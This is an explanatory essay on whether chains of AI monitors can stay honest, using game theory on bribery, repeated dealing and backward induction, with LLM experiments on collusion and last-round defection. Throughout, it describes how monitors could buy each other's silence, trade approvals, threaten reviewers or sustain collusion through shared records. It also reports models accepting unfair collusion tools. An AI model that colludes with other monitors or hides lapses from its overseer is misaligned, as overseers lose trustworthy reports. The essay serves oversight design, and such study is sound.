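Even a reward of 1, which just covers the cost of investigating, would grow to the cap of 20 after about 120 levels. Truthful investigation cannot continue beyond that point, and the failure spreads back to level 1. This estimate is generous, so rewards would probably reach the cap sooner. Raising the cap to 200 would extend the limit to roughly 2,100 levels but not remove it.

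The theorem applies only if detection is imperfect. If investigations always succeeded, G would be 1 and the proof would no longer imply that rewards must grow. If they succeeded 99% of the time, rewards would have to grow by at least 0.05% per level, and with a cap of 20 the limit would be about 6,000 levels.

### Why an endless chain fails too

The earlier argument for unravelling began with a last monitor that nobody checks. Strulovici's game always has another monitor to call on, so bribery must cause the failure in some other way. A version of the game without side payments shows the difference bribery makes.

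Suppose the cost is still 1 and the detection probability 0.5, and every level has a reward of about 6.0 and a punishment of about 17.3. Without side payments, there is an equilibrium in which each monitor investigates truthfully half the time, accuses blindly a tenth of the time and otherwise closes the case. About 46% of accusations are unfounded, and the worker is guilty about 46% of the time. All four strategies earn 0 on average, so no monitor gains by changing its behaviour. Only about a fifth of cases move on from one level to the next. Monitoring is far from perfect, but the rewards stay constant across levels and the overseer gets some true reports.

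The arrangement collapses if monitors can make side payments. A monitor that can prove another's accusation was unfounded gains about 4.3 on average by reporting it, which is its reward of 6.0 minus a one-in-ten chance of losing 17.3. The guilty monitor would pay up to 17.3 to prevent the report, so any payment between 4.3 and 17.3 leaves both better off.

Hurwicz suggested another way to avoid having a last monitor, which is to arrange the chain in a circle so that B monitors A, C monitors how B does so, and A monitors C. Strulovici objects that monitors in a circle have some control over their own monitors, which seems to make collusion easier. He notes that using two monitors at each level might make bribery harder, but that the two would then have to agree on a finding.

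It is less clear how much the full theorem matters in practice. With the numbers above, the failure could begin more than a hundred levels away, at a point few cases would reach, and level 1 would have to foresee it. A monitor that learned only from experience might never discover it. But the condition for refusing a bribe applies even in a chain of three, where an auditor whose reward is smaller than the reviewer's punishment has a reason to accept payment for staying silent.

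### When silent monitors also face investigation

So far, a monitor that announces it found nothing has faced no further checks, so it could hide proof without risk. The billing-code chain is different because the auditor's main job is to check the reviewer's approvals. Strulovici sketches an extension closer to this case. In it, the next monitor investigates whether or not the previous one made an accusation, and the overseer can punish a monitor for shirking or hiding proof as well as for making an unfounded accusation.

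This gives the overseer another way to discourage bribery. A monitor that might lose something by staying silent will report for a smaller reward. But the reward must still be low enough not to tempt the monitor into unfounded accusations. Together, these requirements limit the punishment of the agent under investigation, P₀:

P₀ ≤ λₛbₛPₛ + λₐbₐPₐ.

The subscript s means the investigating monitor stays silent, and the subscript a means it makes an accusation. In each case, P is the investigating monitor's punishment if the next monitor accuses it of misconduct, b is the chance that the next monitor investigates truthfully, and λ is the chance that such an investigation uncovers misconduct. If λₛ and λₐ add up to less than 1, Pₛ or Pₐ must be larger than P₀. The same applies at each later level, so the punishments grow without limit along some path of reports. If λₛ and λₐ were both 0.4, the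 punishments along that path would grow by at least 25% a level, and a punishment of 1 would pass 20 within 14 levels.

The result for the more realistic version of the game is narrower, because the proof does not cover monitors that catch each kind of misconduct at least half the time. AI monitors might fall outside this result, at least for simple shirking, because a complete log of a reviewer's actions shows whether it opened the file. Such a log is less useful for judging whether the reviewer understood what it read or withheld something it noticed.

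An earlier outline of the theory, Strulovici's *Can rules and institutions be sustained by self-interested agents?* (2016), describes another problem with long chains. Each time a monitor investigates and finds nothing, the probability that the original agent was guilty falls. Later monitors then have less to gain from reopening the case, and eventually the expected gain is too small to justify another investigation.

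### What one AI could pay another

The theorem assumes that the receiver of a payment gains as much as the payer loses. It also assumes that both sides keep their bargain, although no court would enforce it. Whether AI monitors could make such a payment depends on what they have to give and what the receiver would do to get it.

It is now technically possible for AI monitors to pay each other in money. Ant International offers a business account that AI agents can use to move money under set permissions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026), and PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026) reports on a service for transactions between agents. Payments between software programs often buy computing time or access to a service, and Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* reports that they are usually well under a dollar.

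AI agents still move little money. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) examined x402, a protocol that lets software pay for something as part of a web request. The protocol had carried about $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments since May 2025. After removing self-payments and other suspect flows, Hodge estimated that AI agents accounted for between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining $25.6 million. The range is wide because an ordinary script leaves the same record as an agent. No human approves each payment, and the amounts are too small to trigger most value-based controls, so a bribe could be hard to spot if monitors had access to payment accounts. But a code reviewer does not need an account, and an overseer can choose not to provide one.

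Even if an AI monitor has access to money, it has a reason to accept a payment only if its training or instructions make it act to obtain money or something money can buy. For example, a monitor with a tight computing budget and instructions to clear a long queue might have a use for extra computing time. A monitor normally can't transfer part of its training score to another monitor, although it may be able to influence the other's score through its reports.

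An overseer might also create a currency by accident. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) proposes a system in which software agents monitor one another and earn a token only when they detect a problem. These tokens could give monitors a reason to check, but if agents could also pass them to one another privately, a guilty agent could use them to buy a monitor's silence.

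Language models can use transferable payments to reach agreements. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where the models defected throughout unless a mechanism was added to encourage cooperation. The two most effective mechanisms for getting capable models to cooperate were contracts, which the players agreed on and which shifted payoffs according to each player's actions, and a mediator to which players could delegate their decisions. The contracts were binding and cooperation benefited all the players, whereas a bribe between monitors would harm the overseer.

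Two monitors that review each other's work could trade approvals instead of money. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested an offer of this kind. Pairs of GPT-6 Luna agents checked each other's work under a rule they could not satisfy, and had fallen into approving the work anyway. One agent then told its partner that its own latest answer might be wrong, pointed out that it had accepted the partner's last answer, and asked for the same in return. The partner accepted the wrong work in only 2 of 27 cases. When an auditor asked whether the required evidence had arrived, none of the 60 answers was a lie, even though a truthful "no" would lose the partner points. So these agents broke one rule together without becoming willing to trade favours or cover for each other. The test was exploratory and used one model and ten pairs. A one-way chain also offers fewer chances to trade, because level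 1 never reviews level 2.

A payment may also lose value in transfer, as when a favour takes the giver a lot of effort but is of little use to the receiver. In the endless chain with constant rewards, the monitor needed about 4.3 to stay silent and the guilty agent would pay up to 17.3. If the monitor valued a payment at less than a quarter of what the guilty agent gave up to make it, no bribe would work and the equilibrium would hold.

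### If monitors have nothing to pay

Without side payments, a monitor with evidence weighs only its own gain from reporting against its own risk. Its reward no longer has to cover the accused's punishment, so the proof that rewards must grow without limit fails. An overseer can use harsh punishments without making silence more valuable to the monitor. A chain with a known last monitor would still unravel under the premises set out earlier, because that argument does not depend on bribes.

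Agents can sometimes silence a monitor without paying it. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) studies an agent that threatens to retaliate against a monitor if the overseer intervenes. If the overseer always acts on a report, the agent can easily tell that the monitor has spoken, so the threat is effective. The paper concludes that the overseer should respond less predictably, so that an intervention reveals less about what the monitor reported. In a chain of AI systems, a worker could make a similar threat if it had some influence over the reviewer, for example by rating its usefulness. To rule out this kind of collusion, an overseer would have to remove such influence as well as access to money.

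### Monitors with other motives

The theorem also assumes that monitors care only about material rewards, punishments and costs. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026) provides some evidence on how language models respond to improper offers. Wang had nine models estimate an account balance on behalf of a human auditor. A partner in the audit firm or the client's finance chief then disputed the estimate without giving evidence. Some of their messages also hinted at a promotion or a job for the auditor, while others contained a neutral remark of similar length.

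Hints that the human auditor would benefit made the models less compliant. They changed their estimates as requested in 52 of 1,484 trials with a hint, compared with 194 of 1,484 with a neutral remark. When the hint came from the client, they referred the matter to a more senior person in 611 of 742 trials, compared with 40 with the neutral remark. The models differed more when the hint came from the partner. The three GPT-6 models referred the matter upward in 72% of those trials, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did. This suggests that many current models treat an obvious inducement as a warning sign. But because the benefit would have gone to the auditor, the experiment does not establish what a model would do if offered something that served its own goals.

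Other evidence is less encouraging. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) offered models tools for colluding against other players in competitive games. Agents sometimes accepted tools they acknowledged were unfair. How often they did so depended on their goals and the wording of the offer. A model that refused a tool described as unfair might accept the same tool without that description, so an overseer cannot assume that a monitor that refuses an open bribe will also refuse one that looks like ordinary cooperation.

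Strulovici's *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?* (2020) concludes that enforcement depends on some people having ethical motives. If all monitors are purely self-interested, rewards and punishments are limited, and neighbours in the chain can strike corrupt bargains, the paper argues that no one will guard the guardians. It uses a narrow definition, in which an agent is non-ethical if its preferences do not depend directly on the truth, like a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The paper treats its impossibility results as a reference point, not as a claim that institutions fail in practice, and suggests professional oaths, careful selection and giving investigators a stake in the truth as ways to escape them.

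In the 2020 model, which leaves out bribery, even a small probability p that a later agent is ethical can motivate earlier ones if the rewards and punishments are large enough, roughly in proportion to 1/p. Similarly, in the three-monitor example, a 5% chance that level 3 was honest was too small with a penalty of 20 but would be just enough with a penalty of 80. If monitors could pay each other, though, the higher penalty would also make a guilty monitor willing to pay up to 80 for silence.

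Earlier monitors also have to believe that the later one may be honest. If level 2 wrongly thinks that level 3 will take bribes or skip the check, level 3's honesty won't affect what level 2 does. An overseer that puts a trustworthy AI system at the end of a chain therefore has to convince the earlier monitors that the system is honest, or train them in conditions where the system regularly catches them.

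## Why a known end can also break up collusion

Strulovici's theorem assumes that a monitor keeps quiet after accepting a bribe. With no court to enforce the bargain, the monitor could take the bribe and report anyway. If the bribe is due only after the case closes, the guilty monitor has no reason to pay it. The bargain can still hold if the two expect to deal with each other again, because each has future favours to lose. But if they know which meeting will be their last, the bargain can collapse through the same backward induction that undoes honest checking.

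### The condition for lasting silence

Suppose two auditors check each other's work on the billing code, and in every case each has evidence that the other skipped a check. Each chooses whether to report the other. One auditor's payoff depends on both choices:

| | Partner stays silent | Partner reports |
|---|---|---|
| **Auditor stays silent** | 1 | −3 |
| **Auditor reports** | 4 | 0 |

Each auditor earns b per case when both stay silent, and an auditor who reports gains an extra g. Here b is 1, and g is 3 whatever the partner does. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the overseer wants the players to defect by reporting.

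If the auditors know that they will meet exactly ten times, both report at the tenth meeting, because neither will need the other's silence afterwards. The same reasoning then leads them to report at every earlier meeting, just as it ended cooperation in the three-round game, but here the result helps the overseer.

Now suppose that after each meeting there is a probability r that the pair will meet again. An auditor that reports today gains g, but its partner responds by reporting it at every later meeting. The auditor therefore gives up b at each of those meetings. Their average number is r + r² + r³ + …, which equals r/(1 − r), so silence can last if

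br/(1 − r) ≥ g, or equivalently r ≥ g/(g + b).

With g = 3 and b = 1, the threshold is 0.75. At that point the auditors expect three more meetings on average, so continued silence is worth 3 in total, the same as the gain from reporting. If the overseer raised the reward for reporting so that g was 9, the threshold would rise to 0.9. Reaching the threshold makes lasting silence possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two auditors that each expect the other to report will both report, however often they meet.

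### Who enforces the bargain

Economists have modelled collusion both with and without an outside enforcer. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, gives the example of an engineer who samples a worker's output and reports the number of faulty pieces to the employer, who cannot see the faults. If the engineer and the worker cannot make hidden transfers to each other, the employer can pay the engineer a fixed wage and get an honest count, since lying would gain the engineer nothing. If they can, any penalty for faulty pieces gives them a joint reason to report fewer and share what they save, which makes the engineer useless to the employer in this example.

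De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) write in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that research in this tradition typically assumes the two sides can strike an enforceable deal. They contrast it with work on self-enforcing deals, which last only while both sides gain by keeping them. *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (Martimort, 1999) presents one such model, in which an interest group's hold over a regulator comes from their repeated dealings. The outcome depends partly on how much each side values the future and on what each side knows.

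Tirole points out that the law does not enforce hidden transfers but repeated dealings often do, though a sense of honour or social custom can also matter in short relationships. He therefore predicts that organisations will keep some relationships short, and gives as examples France's mobile corps of senior civil servants and the use of outside consultants. Another example is the anonymous journal referee, who in effect deals with the author only once.

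An overseer therefore needs to know which kind of bargain its monitors could make. Ending their relationship won't stop an enforceable bargain, such as a program that automatically releases a payment when a case closes without a report. To stop that kind, the overseer has to block the side payment or make reporting worth more than silence. Separating the monitors may be enough if their bargain rests only on future favours.

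### Another level, or another meeting

An overseer can set two probabilities separately. One is the chance that a further level will check the current case, which affects whether monitors do their work. The other is the chance that the same pair will meet again in a later case, which affects whether they can rely on each other's silence. In the three-monitor example, a monitor had a reason to check if the next level checked at least 20% of the time. Combining that figure with the 0.75 from the auditors' game gives four cases:

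| | Same pair likely to meet again (at least 0.75) | Same pair unlikely to meet again (below 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| **Further check likely (at least 0.2)** | Honest reports would deter shirking, but the pair can agree to stay silent | Monitors have a reason to check and to report |
| **Further check unlikely (below 0.2)** | Monitors shirk, and the pair can hide it from the few checks that occur | Monitors shirk, though neither can rely on the other's silence |

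In the top-left case, the auditor may check the reviewer's work carefully and still say nothing. The reviewer then loses nothing by shirking, so the extra level is wasted. An overseer that uses the same three monitors every day, with a known last level, is in the bottom-left case. Rotating the monitors would make their silence less reliable, but the last one would still have no reason to check. Adding an occasional further level without rotation would leave the collusion in place, so the overseer needs to make both changes.

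Rotation also requires a large pool of partners. Suppose there is a 1% chance after each case that the overseer will replace all its monitors, so on average 99 more cases follow. If the overseer draws an auditor's partner for each case at random from a pool of ten, the auditor can expect to meet its current partner about ten more times, well above the three meetings that silence requires. The pool would need at least 34 partners to bring the average below three. Meta's system, which handles more than 25,000 changes a day, would need a far larger pool. If one reviewer handled all those changes and each went to an auditor drawn from a pool of 1,000, the reviewer would meet each auditor about 25 times a day. At that scale, hiding the partners' identities from each other is likely to work better than enlarging the pool.

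The overseer can maintain a long relationship with each monitor, and a record of its work, while constantly changing that monitor's partner. Tirole notes that a long relationship between supervisor and employer may make the supervisor more honest, but he expects it to be a weak check on collusion. The worker knows how hard it worked and can easily tell whether the supervisor covered for it, whereas the employer may need many cases to find out.

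### Rotation in bribery experiments

*Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) tested whether separating pairs of players reduces bribery. In each of 30 rounds, a player in the role of a firm could offer a public official up to 9 talers, the experiment's currency. Making an offer cost the firm 2 talers, and an official who accepted received three times the amount offered. Each accepted bribe carried a 0.3% risk that both players would be thrown out and lose everything they had earned in the game. The official then chose between an honest decision, which paid both players 36 talers, and a corrupt one, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30 and took 3 from each of the 16 other people in the session.

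In an earlier experiment, 18 pairs had stayed together for all 30 rounds. In the new sessions, 54 people changed partners at random every round and could not tell who their partner was.

| | Fixed pairs | Random partners |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered per round (talers) | 2.93 | 1.65 |
| Corrupt decisions | 43.3% | 14.3% |

Both differences were statistically significant. Officials with changing partners were also less likely to return the favour after an offer. In fixed pairs, firms offered on average 3.43 talers more after a corrupt decision than after an honest one, compared with 1.20 more when partners were random. Losing the chance to reward a particular official probably explains much of the drop.

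Everyone knew from the instructions that there would be 30 rounds, so self-interested players who reasoned by backward induction would never have bribed anyone. Yet officials in fixed pairs made the corrupt choice in more than two rounds out of five. The known end did not break up collusion in this experiment, but changing the partners greatly reduced it.

Later experiments broadly agree about rotation. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries reciprocated bribes less often when matched with strangers, and German firms also offered fewer and smaller bribes. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials committed to reciprocating any bribe they accepted. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made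 fewer corrupt decisions. This is surprising if rotation works only by making partners less trustworthy, because these firms could count on officials to reciprocate.

Abbink stresses that the experiment leaves out the drawbacks of rotation, such as the need for training and the loss of familiarity with current work. For an AI auditor, the equivalent might be rereading a large codebase for every case.

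### Collusion between strangers in peer review

In *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, Xing and Brian (2026) model a form of collusion that should be hard to sustain. At large computer science conferences, researchers review one another's papers and can bid for the ones they want to review. Some publicly ask strangers to bid on their paper and give it a high score, and offer to do the same in return.

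The arrangement fails if two strangers deal with each other only once. Writing an inflated review takes effort and risks a penalty, and it cannot improve the review that the partner is writing about a different paper. Both therefore review honestly. Foreseeing this, neither bids on the other's paper, neither reveals which paper is theirs, and nobody posts a message. This holds however valuable a publication is, because that value comes from the partner's choice, not the reviewer's own. Since such messages appear in every submission cycle, Xing and Brian infer that something outside the single exchange enforces the bargain.

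They find that three things help enforce these deals. Authors always see the reviews of their papers, so they know whether a partner assigned to review them kept the promise. Major conferences have deadlines every two or three months, which gives the pair more chances to trade. The groups where people recruit partners also last from one conference to the next, and members can name anyone who broke a promise.

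With repetition, collusion can last if the weight on the next round is at least the effort of doing a favour divided by the benefit of receiving one. This matches the condition above, because a cheat saves the effort, g, and a colluder gains b after subtracting that effort, so the full benefit is g + b. Favours that take less effort therefore lower the threshold. In a simulation with 20,000 agents, 68.2% colluded when they wrote inflated reviews by hand and 91.9% when a language model made the writing easy, although the exact percentages depend on how much the agents are assumed to value a favourable review. An AI reviewer can approve bad work with almost no effort. If it gained only 0.1 by breaking a deal worth 1 per round, a chance of about 9% of meeting again would be enough to sustain the deal.

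Random assignment weakens such deals by making betrayal harder to detect. Bids are private, so when a reviewer is not assigned a partner's paper, the partner can't tell whether the reviewer was unlucky or never bid. Colluders can allow for bad luck by ending the partnership only after several misses in a row. In the simulation, colluders who combined several ways of avoiding detection got the desired paper 67.3% of the time, and a limit of three to five misses punished cheats soon enough without ending too many sound partnerships. When the conference capped the probability of any particular match, the success rate fell to 31.1% and no limit worked. Colluders had to allow at least seven misses to avoid breaking up over bad luck, but any limit above five let cheats benefit.

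### How silence can survive a known last meeting

Collusion with a known end can also survive if the partners are unsure of each other's type, as Xing and Brian note. This reasoning comes from Kreps and his co-authors, and the effect can be strong in the auditors' game. Suppose there is a 10% chance that auditor A is loyal, meaning it stays silent until auditor B reports it, then reports B from then on. Otherwise A is self-interested, as B is. Suppose also that n meetings remain and nobody has yet reported anyone.

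- If B reports now, it earns at most 4 in total, because the arrangement is then over.
- If B stays silent until the last meeting, or until A reports it, B earns n + 3 against a loyal A and at least −3 against a self-interested one. Its average is at least 0.1(n + 3) − 0.9 × 3, or 0.1n − 2.4.

B therefore stays silent whenever more than 64 meetings remain. A self-interested A can foresee this, so it collects 1 per meeting and delays reporting until B's silence is no longer certain. If the two know they will meet exactly 1,000 times, both stay silent for at least the first 935.

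Small doubts thus help colluders that meet repeatedly much more than they help a one-way chain, where monitors have no reputation to protect. An overseer cannot rely on announcing a distant end date to break up collusion in the meantime. If the pair met only a few times, a 10% chance of loyalty would not be enough. With two meetings left, B would stay silent only if it thought loyalty was at least 75% likely.

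### What counts as the same partner

AI monitors might be able to recognise one another and share a record, which Abbink's players could not do. For the condition derived above, two monitors count as the same partner if the later one's behaviour depends on what happened to the earlier one, even if they are different models.

De Chiara and Schwarz show how a public record of rewards can sustain collusion without a lasting relationship. In their model, a firm deals with an endless series of regulators, each of whom serves once. The firm can still win leniency by giving lenient regulators well-paid jobs afterwards, because their successors see that leniency pays. Secret bribes would not have this effect, because later regulators would not see them. The paper cites evidence that patent examiners grant more patents to the law firms they later join. If the firm is patient enough and its rewards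 are public, replacing the regulator after every decision does not prevent collusion.

The same distinction applies to AI monitors. An auditor that starts every case with no memory or record of earlier ones cannot return a favour or retaliate for being reported. Its partners are in effect dealing with a new auditor each time, even if the same model does every audit. The auditor may still be lenient because of its training, or because copies of one model tend to make similar choices. Rotating copies would not change that leniency.

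Two different models that read the same log can count as one partner for this purpose. If the log shows that a reviewer overlooked the previous auditor's lapses, the new auditor can overlook that reviewer's lapses in return. Training can have a similar effect without a log if the developer keeps updating the model on the results of earlier cases.

Copies that share a record are even harder to separate. In the loyal auditor example, anything B has learned about A's loyalty also applies to a copy of A, so replacing A with a copy does not change B's expectations. Replacing A with an unrelated model would disrupt those expectations more, provided that model could not read the record.

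An overseer could keep the full record for itself and show each auditor only the code and the review in question, without names or past results. The auditor would have less evidence and could not see, for example, that the reviewer had approved its last fifty changes without comment.

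## What language models do when they know the last round

A known last round can undo both honest checking and collusion, but only if the monitors foresee what will happen in it. Researchers have mostly tested this foresight in language models by having them play games like the prisoner's dilemma for a stated number of rounds. Several models behave differently in a round they know is the last, but there is much less evidence that they reason back from it to earlier rounds.

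### How people behave near a known end

People in long games of known length tend to cooperate until the last few rounds. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) attributes this finding to experiments by Selten and Stoecker (1986) and by Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018). When people play many such games, they start defecting in earlier and earlier rounds, which suggests that they gradually learn to reason backwards from the end. But Mao and colleagues (2017) found that "resilient cooperators", who keep cooperating even when partners defect, can sustain cooperation over the long run.

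### Three patterns in ten-round games

The largest test of language models is Affonso (2026), *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, in which 25 models from seven developers played 38 games, including several versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The prompts gave the current round number and the total number of rounds. Affonso measured how often each model cooperated in each round, using 7,668 ten-round sequences from games about cooperation. The table gives the percentages for five models.

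| Model | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 79.2 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 73.6 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 65.6 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 57.4 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Affonso distinguishes three patterns. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of last rounds, and Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 had similar rates. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games up to round 9 but in none in round 10. GPT-5 Nano almost always defected. According to Affonso, people usually cooperate in 10% to 20% of last rounds.

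Some models fall between these patterns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated about half as often in round 10 as in round 9, so even closely related models can differ. GPT-4.1's cooperation fell almost as sharply as Gemini 3 Pro's, from a slightly lower starting point.

The models' written reasoning hints at the causes. Claude models mentioned fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round, while Gemini 3 models wrote about trust and reputation until round 9 and about strategy and defection in round 10. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but adds that they may not tend to apply backward induction to such choices.

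The figures for the newest models are imprecise. Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and seven others played only against scripted opponents, in 56 to 90 sequences each. The small rise for Opus 4.6 between rounds 9 and 10 is one game out of 72. Some of the scripts also defected often, which lowered the cooperation rate of any model that retaliated. Over whole games, Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after a partner cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a partner defected. If partners cooperated as often in round 9 as they did overall, Opus 4.6 would have cooperated in roughly three-quarters of the last rounds that followed a partner's cooperation.

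Affonso also pools different games. In one, players share a resource that collapses if they take too much, leaving everyone with nothing. Restraint in that game can be in a player's own interest even in the last round, so backward induction doesn't always predict zero cooperation.

Other studies have found weaker cooperation near a known end. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large shifted towards defection at the end of ten-round games. The models played in English and Vietnamese, and the language sometimes made as much difference as the choice of model.

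Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, describe a more gradual decline. Their Gemini agents bid for a shared resource or chose how much to produce. In their written reasoning, the agents counted the remaining rounds and gave less weight to each other's profits as the end approached. The paper fits this behaviour with an equation in which the weight falls in proportion to the number of rounds left and reaches zero in the last one.

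### Why defecting last is not full backward induction

Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour matches only the first step of backward induction. Reasoning all the way back would have led it to defect from round 1.

There is also a simpler explanation for defecting only at the end. In Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. Against a partner who plays tit-for-tat for ten rounds, the totals are:

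- 30 for cooperating in every round;
- 32 for defecting only in round 10;
- 30 for defecting in rounds 9 and 10;
- 14 for defecting in every round.

Defecting only in round 10 is therefore the best reply to tit-for-tat, one of the scripts Gemini 3 Pro faced. A model could do this by following the rule "defect when there is no next round", without predicting what a rational partner would do. Affonso compares the pattern to the reputation-building that Kreps and his co-authors described, but the data fit either explanation.

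GPT-5 Nano's constant defection is just as hard to interpret. Full backward induction predicts it, but a model that treated every round as a separate game would do the same. Jung and colleagues found that kind of reasoning in Qwen3-8B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before answering. In round 3 of one game, it assumed that its partner would cooperate with some fixed probability, compared the payoffs for that round alone and defected, without considering how its choice might affect the partner later. When the researchers reminded the model that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total, it cooperated more and first defected later. The reminder added no information about the rules or payoffs, so a model defecting because of backward induction would have had no reason to change.

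Varying the number of rounds is more informative. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) told six older models that they would play one, two or four rounds, and compared them with people in an earlier experiment by Pedro Dal Bó. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices and includes, for comparison, a hypothetical player who defects only in the last round.

| Known number of rounds | People | Average of six models | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Defects only in the last round |
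|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 16 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 21 | 38 | 0 | 50 |
| 4 | 21 | 24 | 47 | 2 | 75 |

A player who followed backward induction would never cooperate in a game with a known last round. DeepSeek-R1 comes close to this, but it also defected almost every time in games with no fixed end, so knowing the last round can't explain its behaviour. GPT-4o cooperated more in longer games, as would a player who defected only in the last round, but it also cooperated in over a fifth of the one-round games, where such a player would always defect.

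### Reacting to the description of a game

Some models respond to being told that a game is finite but don't take account of how many rounds are left. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested this with a public goods game. In each of ten rounds, four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so the group gets back 1.6 tokens for each one contributed, but the contributor gets back only 0.4. People start by contributing about half their tokens, then give about 0.9 fewer tokens each round.

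Teo ran the game with models from the Qwen 2.5 family, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). At every size, average contributions rose slightly over the ten rounds. Only the 32-billion-parameter model reacted to the length of the game. The version trained to follow instructions contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens per round when the game had no fixed end. But when Teo pointed out the final round, that version still contributed its usual amount in all but one test setting, and Teo treats the exception as noise.

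Teo attributes this to the model recalling a response associated with a type of game instead of working one out from the current position. In a simpler test, the model still adapted to other players, contributing more when Teo told it that the others were contributing more. These models are small and fairly old. Teo points out that the models in Affonso's study are larger, so the ability to act on a known last round may appear only above the sizes tested here.

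Zheng and his co-authors found a similar effect of wording. The six models cooperated 16% of the time when told that a game would last one round, and 33% when told that it had a zero chance of continuing after the first round, which means the same thing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperation rate rose from 37.5% to 100%.

### Whether experience brings defection forward

People defect in earlier rounds as they gain experience, and Jung and colleagues tested whether language models do the same. They created groups of five agents, all running on the same model, and had every pair in a group play a prisoner's dilemma of exactly ten rounds. The agents then played again with anonymous records of the earlier games in their prompts. The researchers tested five open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters this way and recorded when each agent first defected.

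The agents did not show a clear human-like pattern. Some switched back and forth between cooperation and defection, and others defected early, apparently at random. The round of the first defection was therefore weak evidence of whether the agents had learned to anticipate the end.

In another version, the researchers instructed two of the five agents to be forgiving and not to exploit the final rounds. With reasoning models, the other three agents cooperated about 9 percentage points more often than agents in groups without such partners, and first defected slightly later. With ordinary instruction-following models, the other three cooperated about 10 points less often. The stabilising effect that Mao and colleagues found among people therefore appeared only with reasoning models.

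This experiment tested learning from records in the prompt, not through training. Small models showed no pattern when given these records, but that doesn't rule out unravelling through repeated training, which needs no foresight.

### Experiments in which players never knew the end

High cooperation over a fixed number of rounds is evidence of a failure of backward induction only if the players know the number. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) corrects this mistake in its first release, which compared models' behaviour in a 15-round prisoner's dilemma with the constant defection that backward induction predicts. The prompts gave the current round number but never the total, so the models' cooperation rate of 89% to 95% doesn't show whether they can reason back from a known end.

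The correction also revealed a recording error. Some reasoning models reached their output limit before giving an answer, and the software counted the empty answers as defections. This affected 78% of Kimi K2's recorded choices. The researchers have withdrawn their claim in the first release that Kimi K2 timed its defections strategically.

Two studies from November 2026 also don't tell the players which round is last. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, each game lasts 30 rounds, but the prompt says only that there is a good chance of another round. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, the players know that each round has a 70% chance of leading to another. The results described above for games with a known last round come from older models than the GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 models that Wang tested with improper offers. Newer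 models may look further ahead.

### What carries over to monitoring

These games suggest that a monitor's position in the chain could affect how carefully it works. Gemini 3 Pro faced the same payoffs in rounds 9 and 10 but completely stopped cooperating in round 10. An overseer should not assume that a monitor will work as carefully when it knows it is last, though the Claude models' behaviour is a reason not to assume it will work less carefully either.

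An overseer also can't rely on results from an earlier version of a model. In Affonso's cooperation games, OpenAI's small models went from cooperating 50% of the time (GPT-4o Mini) to 6% (GPT-5 Mini), while Google's went from 8% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 57% (Gemini 3 Flash).

How far ahead monitors look would determine how much of a chain fails. Suppose all three monitors of the billing code behave like Gemini 3 Pro and change course only at the last move. Level 3 then shirks, but levels 1 and 2 still check, so the overseer loses one check instead of three. This may not last, because further training could teach level 2 to shirk too if it checked only to avoid being caught.

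The games above are symmetric, and cooperation benefits a visible partner. In a monitoring chain, however, careful checking benefits the overseer, and in the auditors' game from the previous section, cooperating meant keeping quiet about the partner's skipped checks. If models behaved the same way there, one like Opus 4.6 might stay silent even at the last meeting, and one like Gemini 3 Pro would report its partner only then. GPT-5 Nano, the least cooperative model in the table, would report from the start. But a model might recognise that silence harms the overseer and behave differently.

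A monitor's report also differs from a move in a game. In the game, a model only picks one of two letters, which takes almost no effort, whereas reviewing code takes work that a monitor can do thoroughly, partly or not at all. The report can also be true or false, and a model that readily defects in a game may still be unwilling to say it checked code when it didn't.

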